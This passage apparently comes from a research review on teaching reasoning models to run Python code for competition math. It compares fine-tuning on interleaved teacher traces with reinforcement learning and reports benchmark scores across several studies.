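A student trained on separate traces from the same two teachers scored 40.0% on DeepMath-L, 34.0% on AIME and 50.8% on AMC, far below the starting model on DeepMath-L and AMC. Mixing two styles of trace evidently damaged this student, and joining the solutions to show when to switch styles prevented most of the damage.

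After training on the joined traces, the student ran code on 79.2% of the Combinatorics300 problems and 52.0% of the AMC problems. The difference suggests that it learned something about when code is useful, but it still ran code on about half of the AMC problems, where the starting model did better reasoning in text than using code.

### What a text reasoner loses

Merely offering Python to a reasoning model that hasn't been trained to use it can lower the model's score. Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 50.3% when its prompt mentioned the tool, although it called the tool only 0.07 times per solution. The 30B version's score fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, although it never called the tool.

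As described earlier, fine-tuning on interleaved traces alone damaged text reasoning more, and adding text-only traces reversed most of the damage. In one case, the student trained only on interleaved traces repeated nearly the same line of code more than 1,500 times until it reached the token limit.

Cheng and colleagues also compared traces from two teachers with nearly equal accuracy. gpt-oss-120B wrote short snippets that reused stored variables, while MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer, self-contained programs. The student learned better from the short snippets. After training on them, it made 29.3 calls per problem and wrote 37,200 tokens, compared with 1.2 calls and 68,300 tokens after training on the longer programs. This is some evidence against THINC's use of a fresh Python process for every block, which forces the student to redefine everything.

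They also chose problems that the teacher solved much more often with tools than without. Trained on these problems, the student scored 75.0% on HMMT 2025 with Python, compared with 69.6% when trained on random problems. Adding text-only traces and dropping traces longer than 16,000 tokens raised the score to 82.5%, above the 68.8% the original model scored in text. On BeyondAIME, the same student scored 53.3% with Python, one point below the original model's text score. Fine-tuning on code therefore does not always lower accuracy, but its benefit differed greatly between these two sets of competition problems.

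Reinforcement learning then used each problem both with and without tools:

| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, text only | 82.5 | 68.8 | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| After all training, text only | 79.2 | 71.3 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| After all training, with Python | 96.7 | 86.7 | 71.3 | 68.9 |

The final student could still reason in text, and its text reasoning improved on three of the four tests. It was also 8 to 18 points more accurate with Python than without. Both scores come from the same weights, so a stronger starting model or better training data can't explain that gap.

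Another way to protect a student's reasoning is to leave the reasoning text out of the training loss. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 reasoning models on traces of tool use. Training only on the tool calls and final answers worked better than also training on the thinking text. The 9B student trained on the full traces did worse than before fine-tuning on two of three measures of its answers.

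### Where code still helps

Measuring how much code adds for a student that already reasons at length requires a text-only student trained with the same reinforcement learning. THINC lacks this control, but *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not one of the Li groups cited earlier) includes it. Its method, DART, uses no teacher traces. During training, DART inserts hints to use Python where the student is most uncertain, then rewards correct answers. All the students compared trained on the same 2,795 hard problems and had a limit of about 16,000 tokens. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

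| Training | 4B: AIME 2024 | 4B: AIME 2025 | 4B: GPQA | 8B: AIME 2024 | 8B: AIME 2025 | 8B: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, text only | 52.2 | 46.4 | 66.0 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 58.9 |
| Fine-tuning on long interleaved traces | 44.3 | 38.5 | 55.8 | 35.8 | 30.3 | 35.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, text only | 69.2 | 61.5 | 65.5 | 66.1 | 56.1 | 59.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with code | 73.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 68.9 | 57.6 | 60.0 |

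Imitating interleaved traces lowered every score. Text-only reinforcement learning produced about four-fifths of the 4B student's gain on AIME, and code added four more points. The short token limit may exaggerate text-only training's share, since training also teaches a student to finish within the limit. Even so, a good part of THINC-4B's 13-point improvement over its starting model could have come from training in any format.

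For a student that already reasons well in text, code traces are mainly preparation for reinforcement learning. They can teach the student to use the interpreter throughout a solution, and in *ASTER* this habit led to a better final student. Without the reinforcement learning, they often make the student worse, especially when nothing in the training data preserves its original way of reasoning.

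The benefit is greatest on problems with many cases to count or search. Cheng and colleagues used another model to classify what code did in their 30B student's solutions, and found that the code explored examples or searched more often than it did arithmetic. In one problem, 60 numbers stand in a circle, neighbors differ by at most 1, and the total is zero. The student had to find the largest possible sum of every twelfth number. It passed these conditions to an optimization program, which returned 15, so the student didn't have to work out the best arrangement itself. Tong and colleagues also found that running code gained a larger advantage over reasoning in language as they made their algorithmic tasks harder.

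The competition results probably overstate how widely the benefit of code applies. THINC and *ASTER* both used fine-tuning traces from problems with positive integer answers, which suit a program that tries every case. On GPQA-Diamond, THINC-4B scored 66.5% and its starting model 66.3%, a difference of less than one question. Cheng and colleagues' 4B student gained 4.4 points there with Python, much less than on the competition problems. A student that already reasons well in text has little to gain from code when the difficulty is knowing a fact or choosing the right concept.
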